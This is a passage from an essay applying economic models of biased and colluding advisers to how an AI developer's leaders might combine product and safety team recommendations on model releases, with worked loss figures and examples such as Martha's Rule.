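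Vaccari's results on collusion also support using advisers with opposing biases for yes-or-no decisions where lying carries a penalty. Two advisers who both favour a launch can agree on the same false report when holding is only slightly better, whether they report at the same time or in turn. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because the leaders would hold if the reports differed. Advisers with opposing biases who speak in turn can't make such a deal.

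Sanesi and Vaccari suggest that a second opinion is most valuable when the adviser is independent enough to challenge the first one, accountable enough to face consequences for misleading the decision-maker, and close enough to the process to avoid long delays. These conditions bear on who sets the safety team's pay and whether the team can reach the board without going through the product side.

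Sanesi and Vaccari give the example of Martha's Rule in England's National Health Service. Patients, relatives and staff who fear that nobody is acting on a patient's decline can ask for a rapid review by a different team. According to health service records, some patients have had their treatment changed or been moved to higher levels of care after such requests. Sanesi and Vaccari caution that this doesn't directly test their model, since the doctors may know different things and needn't have opposed preferences. A developer could similarly let any employee request a review from people who don't report to the product side (inference).

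### One merged recommendation

The leaders may instead get a single figure that the teams have agreed on, much as OpenAI's leaders get one recommendation. Suppose the teams share everything they know and choose what to say to minimise their combined losses. If both teams' losses have equal weight, they act like one adviser with a bias of −0.05, halfway between +0.1 and −0.2. The leaders then lose 0.016 (inference), which is better than asking either team alone but much worse than hearing both in turn.

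The weights matter more than the merger itself:

| Product team's weight in the group | Group's bias | Loss | Where the leaders learn least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | −0.05 | 0.016 | below 0.53 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0 | nowhere |
| Five sixths | +0.05 | 0.016 | above 0.47 |
| All | +0.10 | 0.031 | above 0.3 |

The first and third rows have the same loss, but leaders who worry most about dangerous models should prefer the third. They can believe a group that leans slightly towards release when it urges caution, so it can tell them whether a model belongs below 0.13. A group that leans slightly towards caution can't reliably tell them this (inference). It still isn't safe to put the product team in charge of the group, because the leaders would have to know the group's bias and the teams would have to share their evidence honestly.

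Some published work suggests that merging advisers can help. *The informational effects of competition and collusion in legislative politics* found that interest groups in a strong coalition credibly share information with each other, which helps them communicate their joint interests to a legislature. But the groups' private information is about their own preferences rather than a shared fact, so the result applies only loosely to a model release.

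A merged figure also hides how far apart the teams were. If the right release is 0.5, the teams want 0.6 and 0.3. Their merged report of 0.45 looks the same as one from two teams that both wanted 0.45. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this problem among forecasters who are paid for accuracy. They can sometimes raise their total pay, whatever the outcome, by all reporting the same compromise figure. The person who asked them then can't tell whether they had agreed, and may have wanted to combine their views differently.

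Advisers' concern for their reputations causes a further loss of information. Catonini and colleagues describe companion work in which advisers who want to look competent pool their evidence before reporting. However many advisers there are, the decision-maker learns from their joint report only which of two groups the evidence falls into. The group always takes a side because its members can blame each other for a mistake. A single adviser with the same evidence may give her more information, since he alone would take the blame and so may admit that he can't tell.

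Catonini and colleagues also describe a 2020 model by Fehrler and Janas in which the cost of research determines whether a decision-maker should delegate to a group of experts or consult them individually. Handing the decision to the group combines its members' information better when research is cheap. When research is expensive, group members do too little of it, and the decision-maker does better to consult them one at a time and decide herself. Weeks of testing by human experts are expensive, so this favours asking for separate reports on the hardest dangers, even if the company merges its advice on routine ones (inference).
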